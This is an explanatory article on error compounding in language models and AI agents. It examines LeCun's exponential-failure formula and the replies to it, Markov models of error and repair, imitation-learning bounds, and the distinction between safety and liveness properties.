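# Error compounding and recovery in language models and AI agents

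## The argument that errors must compound

Error compounding is the build-up of failure over a process of many steps, where any step can go wrong and later steps depend on earlier ones. In artificial intelligence, the term comes up mostly in a dispute about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task through a long series of actions. One side argues that the chances of getting each step right multiply, so even a small error rate makes failure nearly certain on any long task. The other side replies that models often correct their mistakes along the way, so the multiplication does not apply. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for twelve years a leading researcher at Meta, made the best-known version of the first argument, and much of the later debate is about a one-line formula from his slides.

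### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the models in wide use are autoregressive: they produce text one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Rai, in *Large Language Models*, a set of university lecture slides, writes the probability of a whole text as a product,

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

where a neural network supplies every factor. To write, a program runs the network on the text so far and gets a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. "You shift that word into the input" is how LeCun puts it in an interview passage that *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces.

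The basic loop never deletes a token after appending it. The network predicts from its own earlier output just as it does from the user's words, so a false sentence becomes part of the input for later predictions, along with the true ones.

For an agent, the natural unit is a larger one, the step, which consists of a thought, an action such as running a command, and the observation that comes back. A run is a complete attempt at a task. The argument works with either unit. An agent with a 1% chance of ruining the task at each step would complete a 100-step run without ruining the task 37% of the time.

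### LeCun's formula

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces the argument to LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The paper's abstract, which Benzon copied to the forum LessWrong in *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a machine that plans with a learned model of the world. The abstract does not include the error formula. The formula reached a wide audience in March 2023, when LeCun used it in his opening statement at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory grounding, and then posted it in a Twitter thread. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, preserves the thread.

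LeCun starts from a tree. Each branch is a possible next token, so each path from the root is a possible text, and inside the tree of all texts lies a smaller tree of "correct" answers. Let e be the probability that a newly generated token exits the smaller tree. The first token stays inside with probability 1 − e. If the same holds for the second, both stay inside with probability (1 − e)², and for an answer of length n

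P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

The chance of success decays geometrically. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the chance halves about every ln 2 / e tokens.

| e per token | Success halves every | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 tokens | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 tokens | 99% | 90% | 37% |

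For an even chance of producing 10,000 tokens without an error, e must be no higher than about one in 14,400. LeCun allowed in the thread that training can make e smaller, but held that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He added that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, doesn't remove the divergence either. In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture a year later, LeCun (2024) called autoregressive models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

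Even if one accepts all of the algebra, it does not show that the models are "doomed". The usable length is roughly 1/e tokens, so halving e doubles it, and whether that is discouraging depends on how hard e is to halve. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, suspects that the large laboratories simply used data, computing power and heavy post-training to reduce e until the usable length exceeded what users need. His evidence is circumstantial. He points out that in 2022 a person had to supervise nearly every step, and that by 2026 long agent runs are routine, with no fundamental change to the architecture. Longer usable outputs could also mean that models got better at recovering from errors.

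LeCun's proposed redesign is a system that chooses an answer before writing it, which he described to Lex Fridman in March 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). An energy-based model takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a single number, near zero when the answer suits the question and large when it does not. The system looks for an answer that makes the number small, searching over abstract internal representations because trying out strings of words would be far too slow. A decoder then turns the result into text. The decoder can be an ordinary autoregressive model, so the system can still write token by token once it has chosen the answer. The Harvard slides apply the same kind of search to the forecasts of a world model, a learned simulator of what each action would lead to, with "guardrail" costs on every state in the plan.

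An energy function scores a whole answer at once, so it makes no token-by-token commitments whose errors could compound. Miranda compares the computation needed to turn scores into probabilities. An autoregressive model needs on the order of V · T operations for a vocabulary of V tokens and a text of T tokens. An energy function over whole texts needs a sum over V^T sequences, which nobody can compute, and the standard way of training a probabilistic model requires that sum. It is also not obvious that planning escapes compounding. LeCun's slides show the same world model applied at every time step, and he told Fridman that a world model can be inaccurate. Errors in an imagined plan could then grow with the plan's length, unless the system keeps observing the world and replanning.

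LeCun has kept using the formula. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reports that his slides for an NYU seminar on 10 September 2025 had the same equation and conclusion, with the added words "assuming independence of errors". But his emphasis has shifted. In a debate with the Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown in late 2025, covered by The Decoder, LeCun argued that token prediction works for language because a dictionary is finite, and fails on physical reality because reality is continuous and high-dimensional. digifella's *Yann LeCun's Argument* (2026), a second-hand summary of a talk he gave at ETH Zurich, likewise centres on common sense and physical understanding. This is a separate objection, which could be right even if (1 − e)^n is useless as a description of language models.

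### What has to be true for the formula to hold

Miranda lists three assumptions: e is the same at every position, errors at different positions are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" but still concluded that errors compound exponentially.

Even at a fixed average error rate, the share of answers without errors depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each and gets 1% of all tokens wrong, or 1,000 tokens in total. If the errors are independent, practically every answer contains at least one. If they are concentrated in five answers with 200 wrong tokens each, the other 95 answers are error-free, and the success rate is 95% instead of roughly zero.

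Still, independence is an assumption the argument can do without, if one restates it. Call the hazard rate h_t the probability of failing for good at step t, given no such failure so far. Then the chance of getting through n steps is exactly

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_n),

by the definition of conditional probability, whatever the dependence between steps. If the hazard never drops below some fixed c > 0, this product is at most (1 − c)^n, and success still decays exponentially. So a constant rate is dispensable as well; a floor under the rate is enough. To escape, the hazard has to keep falling as the run goes on, fast enough that all the hazards together add up to a finite number, in which case the product levels off above zero. The packed example has a falling hazard: an answer still clean after several hundred tokens is very probably one of the 95.

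LeCun's argument depends most on an assumption he did not flag, that there is no way to recover from an error. He pictures possible texts as a tree, where a path that has left one part can never rejoin it. Whether real text behaves like this depends on what counts as leaving a part of the tree.

### Two readings of e

Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 is 398, then checks the product by parts (340 + 68) and ends with 408. It is unclear whether this response left the tree of correct answers, because it contains an error but reaches the right result.

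If e is the chance of a wrong token, the model made an error at "398". On this reading, e can be measured by counting wrong tokens, and (1 − e)^n is the probability that a text contains none. But that is not the probability that the answer is right. The argument fails on this reading because a model can correct a wrong token later and still reach the right answer, as it did here.

If e is the chance of a token from which no correct answer can be reached, "398" was harmless and the model never left the tree. The formula survives, as the hazard-rate product with a constant rate. The trouble is that e has stopped being visible. A model that slips on 1% of its tokens might have an e of 1%, or of one in a million, and counting slips will not tell you which. Even "can be reached" needs care. Any text at all can continue with the words "that was wrong, the answer is 408", so hardly any token is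 fatal in principle, provided only the final answer counts. What matters in practice is whether the model will write that continuation before it stops, and the formula has no term for this. (If every sentence has to be true, or the mistake was an email that has already gone out, the correction comes too late, and the harsher reading is the right one.)

Miranda explicitly defines e as the probability of an "unrecoverable" error. LeCun's slide fits that definition too, but his case for a sizeable e relies on visible errors. When Fridman observed that there "appears to be" a non-zero probability of making a mistake, LeCun agreed and went straight to exponential drift. That conclusion requires models to make unrecoverable mistakes at a rate that does not decline, which is much harder to show than the obvious fact that they make mistakes.

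### The replies, and the reply to the replies

Gwern (2023), a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected on 27 March 2023, within days of the thread, that LeCun was wrong to claim a "monotonic worsening of error". Gwern's counterexample was inner monologue, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* explained that during a monologue a model can reach a wrong answer, revise it, and end up right, so the probability of error rises and then falls. One such case is enough to refute the claim that error can only rise with length, so it rules out the first reading of e but does not affect the second.

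The post responds to a more careful defence of LeCun by a forum user named Razied, who relied mainly on how models are trained and less on the formula. A model learns from text that people wrote. Once it generates, it reads its own output, which differs slightly from human text, and each odd token pushes it further from anything it saw in training. Robotics researchers know the problem from behaviour cloning, in which a machine learns only by copying an expert and so never sees how to recover from mistakes the expert would not make. Data that shows recoveries would fix this, but Razied thought the data set would have to be many times bigger than the internet. He also granted that the problem "is not coming from the autoregressive part", which means a model could keep writing token by token and stay coherent if it had learned to correct small deviations. The post replies that a model may only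 need to learn to correct small deviations, since a mistake corrected at once never grows. It also suggests, in what the author admits is speculation, that human language may contain enough of the pattern of human thought for a model to learn that pattern by imitation.

In the comments, a defender of the argument separated the claim about factual errors, which he agreed inner monologue had refuted, from a claim about probability. Let p be the process behind human text and q the model. A long text of n tokens from q typically has probability exp(−n(D + H_q)) under p, where H_q is the model's entropy per token and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, which measures how far q differs from p. A typical human text of the same length has probability exp(−n·H_p). The ratio of the first probability to the second is exp(−nτ), where τ = D + H_q − H_p, so if τ is positive, the model's text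 becomes exponentially less like human text as it grows. He argued that τ must be positive because a model with a limited context has higher entropy than p. This holds if the model is a faithful copy of p with a shorter memory, but it can fail if the model always picks its most likely token, because its entropy is then very low.

The bigger problem with the argument is that it treats unlikely text as wrong. The post's author replied that such ratios shrink exponentially for almost any two distributions over long sequences, and that nobody wants a model to reproduce a particular person's text. The goal is for each next token to make sense given the ones before.

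Fridman asked LeCun whether there is "a kind of gravitational pull towards the truth", given that the truth is well represented in the training data. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, takes this as asking whether generation corrects itself, and calls it "a completely reasonable rebuttal". LeCun said no, arguing that fine-tuning might cover 80% of the questions people ask, but the space of possible prompts is so vast that the system will produce nonsense on the rest. This claim about which prompts go badly may well be true, but it does not address whether a model can recover after making an error on one of them.

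A better argument for LeCun's side is that a model's corrections come from the same fallible process as its mistakes. The network that wrote a false sentence also has to detect the error, while reading a text that presents the sentence as fact. In an example from Razied, he had GPT-4 play against a strong chess program and told it to check after choosing each move that the move was legal. It played legal and decent moves until about 30 moves in. Then it got the positions of its king and rooks wrong, proposed three illegal moves, picked one, and wrote a paragraph explaining why it was legal. This is one game by a model from 2023, and Razied was by then less convinced that language models were doomed. But the mechanism is general, and this kind of check can also lead a model to abandon a right answer.

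Even a corrector that works only some of the time breaks the assumption that a system never recovers from an error. How much it helps depends on how often it works. Miranda proposes to test this by plotting success against length for autoregressive systems paired with a hard verifier, such as the type-checker of the proof language Lean, which accepts or rejects each step. One could then check whether the plot is fitted better by (1 − e)^n or by a two-state chain, in which a mistaken system has some fixed chance of becoming sound again at each step.

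## What the mathematics says when errors can be repaired

The two-state chain that Miranda proposes as a rival to (1 − e)^n is small enough to solve by hand. At each step an agent is either sound or mistaken. A sound agent becomes mistaken with probability a, the error probability, and a mistaken one becomes sound again with probability b, the recovery probability. The chances depend only on the current state, and nothing else can happen. (The probability a covers every way of going wrong, including a model that talks itself out of a right answer.)

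### Mistakes that come and go

Picture a large number of such agents running side by side. In the long run, as many of them leave the mistaken state at each step as enter it. If m is the share that are mistaken, then a(1 − m) = bm, so

m = a / (a + b).

An agent that starts without an error has probability m · (1 − (1 − a − b)^t) of being in error after t steps, and each period of error lasts 1/b steps on average.

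An agent with a = 0.03 and b = 0.59 slips about once in 33 sound steps and stays mistaken for about 1.7 steps. These rates are only illustrative, since real ones have to come from step-by-step records of agents at work. The probability that the agent is mistaken levels off at 4.8% within about five steps, so it is sound with probability 95% after 100 steps and also after 10,000. Without repair, the probability of being sound after 100 steps would be 0.97^100, or about 5%.

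Suppose a correct run has probability a of going wrong at each step, and a run that has gone wrong has probability b of recovering at each step. If only the final state counts, the chance of success levels off at b/(a + b) as the run gets longer, rather than decaying to zero. If every step has to be right, repair doesn't help, and the chance of success over n steps is still (1 − a)^n.

The level depends on the ratio of the error rate a to the repair rate b, so a weak corrector can be nearly useless. With a = 0.03 and b = 0.03, the agent is mistaken half the time. If b falls to 0.003, success still levels off above zero, but the agent is mistaken 91% of the time and its mistakes last 333 steps on average.

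### A state with no way back

The two-state chain leaves out permanent mistakes. A third state, lost, represents them, and an agent can never leave it. A mistaken agent becomes lost with probability c per step. A sound agent can also become lost directly, with probability d, by taking an irreversible step.

Let E be the expected number of steps until loss for a sound agent, and F the same for a mistaken one. Each agent takes one step and then continues from wherever it has landed, so

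E = 1 + (1 − a − d)E + aF
F = 1 + bE + (1 − b − c)F.

The equation for F gives F = (1 + bE)/(b + c). Substituting this into the equation for E and solving,

E = (a + b + c) / (ac + d(b + c)).

With a = 0.03 and b = 0.59 as before, and c = 0.006, the table shows the average number of steps before the agent is lost, and the probability that it is not yet lost after a given number of steps.

| Case | Expected steps to loss | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
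|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mistake is fatal | 33 | 5% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Repair, c = 0.006, d = 0 | 3,480 | 97% | 75% | 6% |
| Repair, c = 0.006, d = 0.0001 | 2,610 | 96% | 68% | 2% |
| Repair, c = 0, d = 0.0001 | 10,500 | 99% | 91% | 39% |

Repair makes the agent last about a hundred times longer because a mistaken spell ends in loss with probability c/(b + c), which is 1% here. So the agent makes about a hundred mistakes, about 35 steps apart, before one ends in loss.

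Even with repair, the chance of not being lost still falls geometrically after the first few steps, at about 0.03% per step when d = 0. Repair changes only the rate of the decay. If the agent makes any mistakes, the decay disappears only when c and d are both 0, which brings back the two-state chain.

Turning the formula upside down shows where the losses come from:

1/E = c · a/(a + b + c) + d · (b + c)/(a + b + c).

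This is a weighted average of c and d, with weights that are roughly the shares of time the agent spends mistaken and sound. In the example, c is 60 times as large as d, but the agent is sound about 95% of the time, so d still accounts for a quarter of the losses. Better repair doesn't prevent those losses. Even if no mistake ever became permanent, the agent would last only about 10,500 steps, slightly more than 1/d because a mistaken agent in this model can't make the direct jump. Past that point, the agent can last longer only if d is smaller.

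The three-state chain also makes Miranda's test harder to interpret. If a plot of success against length shows a geometric decline of 0.03% per step, the agent might make one mistake every 3,480 steps and never repair any, or it might make one every 33 steps and repair 99 out of 100. The curves would be almost identical, apart from a small drop at the start. A good geometric fit therefore doesn't show that errors are unrecoverable, but a researcher who compares only (1 − e)^n with the two-state chain could wrongly conclude that they are. Miranda's remark that recovery "changes the exponent" describes the three-state chain better than the two-state one he proposes. Researchers have to look at what happens inside the runs to tell the two agents apart.

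The model also assumes that an agent is as likely to repair a mistake made fifty steps ago as one made in the previous step. A bug probably gets harder to fix as later work comes to rely on it. In that case b falls during a spell, and the agent is lost sooner than the formula predicts using the initial b.

### Hazards that change over time

In the three-state chain the hazard rate quickly settles at a constant, so the decay is geometric. If the hazard instead keeps falling and is always below 1, the survival probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃) … stays above zero if and only if the hazards have a finite sum.

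The proof uses the fact that 1 − h is never more than e^(−h). The product is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum, so an infinite sum forces the product to zero. Conversely, if the sum is finite, then from some step onward the remaining hazards add up to less than ½. The chance of failing at any of those later steps is at most the sum of their hazards, so the agent survives all of them with probability at least ½. The finitely many earlier factors are positive, so the whole product is positive.

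An agent can be certain to fail eventually even if its hazard falls to zero. Hazards of 0.01/t² and 0.01/t both start at 1% and fall to zero. The hazards 0.01/t² add up to 0.016, and the chance of never failing is 98.4%. The hazards 0.01/t have an infinite sum, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so an agent with this hazard will eventually fail with probability 1.

But "eventually" can be a very long time. With a hazard of 0.01/t, the chance of survival is 93% after 1,000 steps and 87% after a million, and it takes about 10^30 steps to fall to 50%. The three-state agent with d = 0 has a constant hazard of 0.03%, and its chance of survival falls to 50% after about 2,400 steps. Both agents are doomed in the sense of LeCun's slides, but for the first this makes no practical difference. The size of the hazard over the lengths that people use matters much more than the limit of the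 survival probability.

### A few decisive tokens

One reason the hazard might fall is that only a few tokens in a text can ruin it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a model on this idea. They divide the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, whose correctness depends on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. With an error rate for each group,

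P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k).

If e_non goes to zero as context accumulates, the probability of success depends on how k grows with n. If k grows like log n, the probability falls as a power of n. If k grows like √n, it falls faster than any power of n but more slowly than exponentially. If k stops growing, because even a book rests on a limited number of critical decisions, the probability stops falling.

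The table shows how much this matters if the error rate is 1% on key tokens and zero on the others.

| Growth of k | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 9% of n | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| k = √n | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| k = 10 · log₁₀ n | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| k stays at 50 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

The 9% row is based on evidence that Arbuzov and colleagues cite themselves. Fang and colleagues found that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite experiments in which perturbing a carefully chosen 5% to 10% of the tokens is enough to flip a model's decision. If the percentage of key tokens is fixed, k grows in proportion to n, and the decay is geometric again, about eleven times slower than if every token were key. At one point they describe k/n as "small and stable", which conflicts with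 their hypothesis that k grows more slowly than n.

The paper's strongest evidence that k is bounded comes from a method that compresses a model's context by 99% and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. This shows that a model can work with very little of what it has read, but not how many of the tokens it writes would ruin the text if they were wrong, which is the number k should represent. A wrong sign in a sum can ruin the answer even if the sign doesn't depend on anything far back in the text.

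The tokens outside the key group cause trouble as well. For success to level off, it isn't enough that e_non goes to zero, as the hazard 0.01/t showed; these errors have to have a finite sum too. And the model has no term for repair. Arbuzov and colleagues call self-correction in the middle of a text "routine", but a wrong key token counts as a failure in their formula whatever comes after it. (They do discuss a different remedy, voting among several samples, which helps when the samples go wrong in different places.)

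The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured k, e_key and e_non together on one benchmark, and it describes the decay regimes as "arguments from supporting evidence rather than fitted curves". The model is best read as a list of ways in which (1 − e)^n could be wrong. Errors plausibly concentrate at a few decisions, but this alone doesn't change the form of the decay.

### An attempt to prove that errors compound

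*Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, gives the most explicit theoretical defence of compounding from 2026. It compares a generated text of length L with a target text, using a distance measure suited to the task. For code, this might be whether both pass the same tests. The gap between the generated text so far and the target produces a "drift", which pushes later tokens further from what they should be. According to one of the paper's propositions, drift raises the error rate at later steps, the chance of ending up too far from the target is at least 1 − e^(−εL), and reliability falls exponentially with the accumulated drift.

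As printed, the proposition's exponential bound assumes that the error rate at each step is at most ε. A model that never makes an error satisfies this for every ε, but its texts don't fail with probability 1 − e^(−εL). The inequality in the proof needs rates of at least ε. Changing "at most" to "at least" fixes the algebra, but the proposition then assumes that the error rate never falls below some positive value, which is the point the two sides dispute.

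The proof also assumes that "the sequence is correct only if every step is correct", which rules out repair by definition. Majumdar suggests elsewhere that drift should count only when the model's output has settled on a meaning from which it can't get back to the target. This definition is sensible and amounts to reading e as the chance of an unrecoverable error, but the rate of such errors is still unknown.

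The part about drift, which is the only part that would explain why errors lead to more errors, also has a problem. Majumdar assumes that similar beginnings lead to similar continuations, which puts an upper limit on how much harm a given drift can do. The proof then needs a lower limit, which this assumption can't imply. It gets one by using Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating two measures of the difference between probability distributions, in the wrong direction.

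Majumdar's distinction between kinds of text is still useful. He suggests that most dependencies in code are local, so an error affects the next few tokens and then stops mattering, except through a few long-range links such as function calls. In a poem any line may depend on any other, so an early error can affect everything after it. In his simple model of the poem, the error rate by the end is up to e^x times the initial rate, where x measures how strongly errors feed on each other. For x = 3 that is a factor of about 20, and the total number of errors is about six times what it would have been without feedback. For fixed x, these factors don't grow with length. Although Majumdar defends the idea that errors compound, he expects that a checker which gives feedback during generation will slow the degradation of code much more than that of poetry.

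### The cost of one wrong action

Researchers in imitation learning, which includes behaviour cloning, proved theorems about compounding errors more than a decade before the argument about language models. Their results distinguish between whether recovery is possible from the learner's current state and whether the learner knows how to recover. Both chains combine these in a single number, b.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed behaviour cloning. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. The learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε, on average over the situations that the expert gets into. Then the learner's total expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

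T²ε.

The square arises because the learner has T chances to go wrong, and once it does, it may be in a situation unlike any it has seen and incur the maximum loss at every remaining step. The theorem assumes nothing about what happens away from the expert's path, so it must also cover learners that never recover.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems really are this bad. They reproduce an example by Kääriäinen from 2006, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Its error rate is ε when it sees the correct previous item. When it has to rely on its own previous output, the expected number of mistakes over T items is

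T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

This equals the number of mistaken steps in the two-state chain with a = b = ε, where the program is no more likely to get out of a mistake than to get into one. With ε = 1%, it makes about 0.5 mistakes in 10 items, 29 in 100 and 476 in 1,000. If errors didn't spread, it would make 0.1, 1 and 10. The number of mistakes grows quadratically at first, as in the theorem, then linearly once the program is wrong about half the time. The bound T²ε stops being informative a little earlier, at T = 1/ε, where it reaches the highest possible cost. That is also roughly the length at which (1 − e)^n falls sharply. The theorem bounds the cost of mistakes in the same situation for which LeCun's formula gives the chance of making none.

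Ross, Gordon and Bagnell then show when the square disappears. Suppose that a single wrong action, followed by expert play for the rest of the task, costs at most u more than expert play throughout. Suppose also that the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε on average over the situations that the learner itself gets into. Then its extra cost is at most

uTε.

In the proof, control passes from the expert to the learner one step at a time. At first the expert plays all T steps, then the learner plays the first step and the expert plays the rest, then the learner plays the first two, and so on. Each change adds at most u, and only when the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, which happens with probability ε on average. After T changes, the learner plays the whole task, and the total added is at most uTε.

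If a car drifts slightly towards the edge of its lane, an expert can steer it back within a few steps, so u is small. If the car has driven off a cliff, no expert can help, so u is about T and the bound is as bad as T²ε. So u depends on the task rather than the learner. When only the final answer in a text counts, u is small because a competent writer can nearly always cross out a mistake and continue.

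A small u isn't enough, because the theorem also requires the learner to do well in the situations its own mistakes create, which behaviour cloning doesn't teach. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to teach this. It lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation that came up, adds the answers to the training data, and trains again. They prove that, with enough data in each round and a suitable loss function, roughly uT rounds are enough to find a learner within about uTε of the expert, where ε is now the error rate of the best single policy over all the situations that came up in training. In experiments on steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

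With DAgger, a learner needs to see recoveries only from the mistakes it tends to make, not from every conceivable one. This is relevant to Razied's worry that a language model would need an impossibly large set of examples of recovery. The learner can generate the mistakes itself, but it needs someone or something that knows the right next step.

### When length drops out of the bound

For years the natural conclusion was that copying alone leads to quadratic costs, and that only practice with an expert at hand avoids them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for training language models to predict the next token. Suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the total reward for a run lies between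 0 and R, and that the set Π of policies the learner chooses from is finite and contains the expert. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner trained on N demonstrations falls short of the expert by at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / N.

The length T doesn't appear in this bound, but it can come back through R or through the size of Π. If there is one reward for the whole run, R stays fixed. If there is a reward at every step, R grows with T. And if the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, the size of Π need not depend on T, whereas with a separate policy for each step ln|Π| grows with T. The bound therefore grows with length as follows:

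| | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for every step |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole run | no growth | linear |
| A reward at every step | linear | quadratic |

The proof counts runs in which the learner and the expert disagree, rather than individual steps. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree anywhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. The proof therefore doesn't have to account for the shift into unfamiliar situations, which caused the difficulty in the older analysis. The logarithmic loss keeps the chance of a disagreement in a run below a bound that depends on N and Π.

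The bound from Foster and colleagues holds even for a learner that never recovers from an error, because the proof allows the learner to lose the entire reward after a single disagreement with the expert. The bound limits the sum of the hazards. If N is large enough to keep the chance of any disagreement at 5%, the hazards add up to about 5% over a run of 100 steps and also over a run of 10,000, so the average hazard per step must be a hundred times smaller in the longer run. LeCun's conclusion can therefore be avoided in two ways, by repairing errors or by making fewer of them per step as tasks get longer. Foster and colleagues give conditions for the second.

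They also find that recoverability helps less than people had thought. Their parameter µ plays the same role as u, the largest loss from one wrong action followed by expert play. When there is a reward at every step, no method can guarantee a shortfall that grows more slowly than linearly with T for every set of policies, even with µ = 1 and an expert to consult during training. Behaviour cloning with shared parameters already achieves linear growth.

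Human writers don't always make the same choice in the same situation, so the case of a random expert matters for language. The bound still doesn't depend on T if there is one reward for the whole run, but the shortfall shrinks only like 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² in the worst case. Repair matters again here, because the growth is only linear under a condition much like recoverability, that no single action changes the expected future reward by more than a constant amount.

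In the experiments, Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate other neural networks on tasks whose length they could vary. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, with lengths from 50 to 500 steps, the shortfall barely depended on length, and in the game it shrank slightly as length increased. In their test of text generation, however, the shortfall grew with length for the same number of demonstrations. A small transformer had to complete sequences of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and it earned a reward only if the whole sequence was valid.

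They attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex policy, so that Π has to grow with T. They use the size of the expert network's weights as a rough measure of complexity, and it did increase with length. That is consistent with the theory, but writing longer texts plausibly requires a more complex policy too, and in that case the theorem doesn't guarantee that length will stop mattering.

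The assumption that Π contains the expert seems the least likely to hold for language models. It held by design in the experiments, because the imitator had the same architecture as the network it copied. No language model can reproduce human writing exactly, if only because its context is limited. Foster and colleagues also consider the case where the best available policy still disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε₀ per step. For the simplest form of behaviour cloning, which just counts disagreements, the bound gains an extra term of order R · T · ε₀. They note that this cannot be improved in general, so the bound depends on length again.

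With the logarithmic loss, the run length T can still be removed, but only by measuring the misfit over whole runs with the χ² divergence, which itself depends on T. If steps are independent and the misfit at each one is x, the misfit over the run is (1 + x)^T − 1, which grows exponentially with T.

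## Recoverable mistakes and irreversible violations

The three-state chain has a state that an agent can never leave, but which events lead there depends on what people require of the agent. Computer scientists have sorted requirements by whether a violation can be irreversible since the 1970s, when they were looking for ways to prove that programs running side by side behave correctly.

### Requirements that a single event can break

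*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which require that something never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something does happen. In one of its examples, one process adds messages to a shared buffer and another removes them. One safety property is that the first process never adds a message to a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program eventually stops. "Safety" is a technical term here, and a program can break a safety property without hurting anyone.

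Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave exact definitions. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A property P is a set of such runs, namely those that meet the requirement. Write σ for a run and σᵢ for its first i states. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that

σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β.

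A violation of a safety property is complete after a finite part of the run, and nothing later can repair it. Alpern and Schneider call the bad event "irremediable" because the requirement was that it never happen. A property P, treated as a set of runs, is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P. No finite record can prove a violation of a liveness property, because the good event might still come.

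They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Finish the report without showing anyone the salary data" combines the safety property of never showing the data with the liveness property of eventually finishing the report. An agent that does nothing satisfies only the safety property. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) warn of the same problem with the example of a program that keeps two processes from using a resource at the same time by never letting either use it.

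### Requirements that tolerate mistakes

Temporal logic is a notation for requirements of this kind. □p means that p holds at every step from now on, and ◇p means that p holds at some step, now or later. The arrow → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". □◇p means that at every step, p holds then or later, so p holds infinitely often. ◇□p means that p holds at every step from some point on.

The table applies the notation to an agent's errors. The last column gives the chance that the two-state agent meets each requirement if it runs forever. This agent makes and repairs mistakes at fixed rates and never enters a state it can't recover from.

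| Requirement | Formula | Kind | Two-state agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | □¬wrong | safety | 0 |
| Every error is eventually repaired | □(error → ◇repaired) | response | 1 |
| Sound again and again | □◇sound | recurrence | 1 |
| Sound for good from some point on | ◇□sound | persistence | 0 |

The agent fails the last requirement because it never stops making new mistakes. The response and recurrence requirements are closely related. Manna and Pnueli show that a response property holds exactly when there are infinitely many steps at which nothing is waiting for a response. But the two requirements can differ if each error is tracked separately. For example, a team may fix every bug within a month and still never have a bug-free program, because new bugs keep arriving.

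A response property also allows a repair to come after a million steps. People usually want a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property. If every error has to be gone within ten steps, an error still present at the eleventh is a violation that no later repair can undo. In the two-state agent with a = 0.03 and b = 0.59, a mistake outlasts ten steps with probability 0.41^10, or about one in 7,500. A new mistake begins about every 35 steps, so the agent misses the deadline about once in 260,000 steps. It will eventually miss, but how often depends almost entirely on how well it repairs. Repair can therefore help with a safety property if the requirement leaves time for it.

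### The same event under different requirements

Suppose an agent types a wrong figure into one cell of a draft budget. If the requirement is "never wrong", the run has already failed. If the requirement is "correct on delivery", or

□(delivered → correct),

the run is still fine, because the agent hasn't delivered anything. This second formula is a safety property too. Lamport's example of a safety property was much the same requirement for a program that stops: given correct input, it must not stop without having produced the correct output. The two requirements differ in which event breaks them, typing the figure or handing it over. The handover is a point of commitment, a step after which a mistake can no longer be undone.

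Most events are like the wrong cell in that they break some reasonable requirements and leave the agent able to meet others.

| Event | Requirement it breaks | Requirement the agent can still meet | Can anyone restore the earlier state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cell in a draft | never wrong | correct on delivery | yes, by retyping the cell |
| Email sent with a wrong figure | no wrong figure goes out | every wrong figure gets a correction | no |
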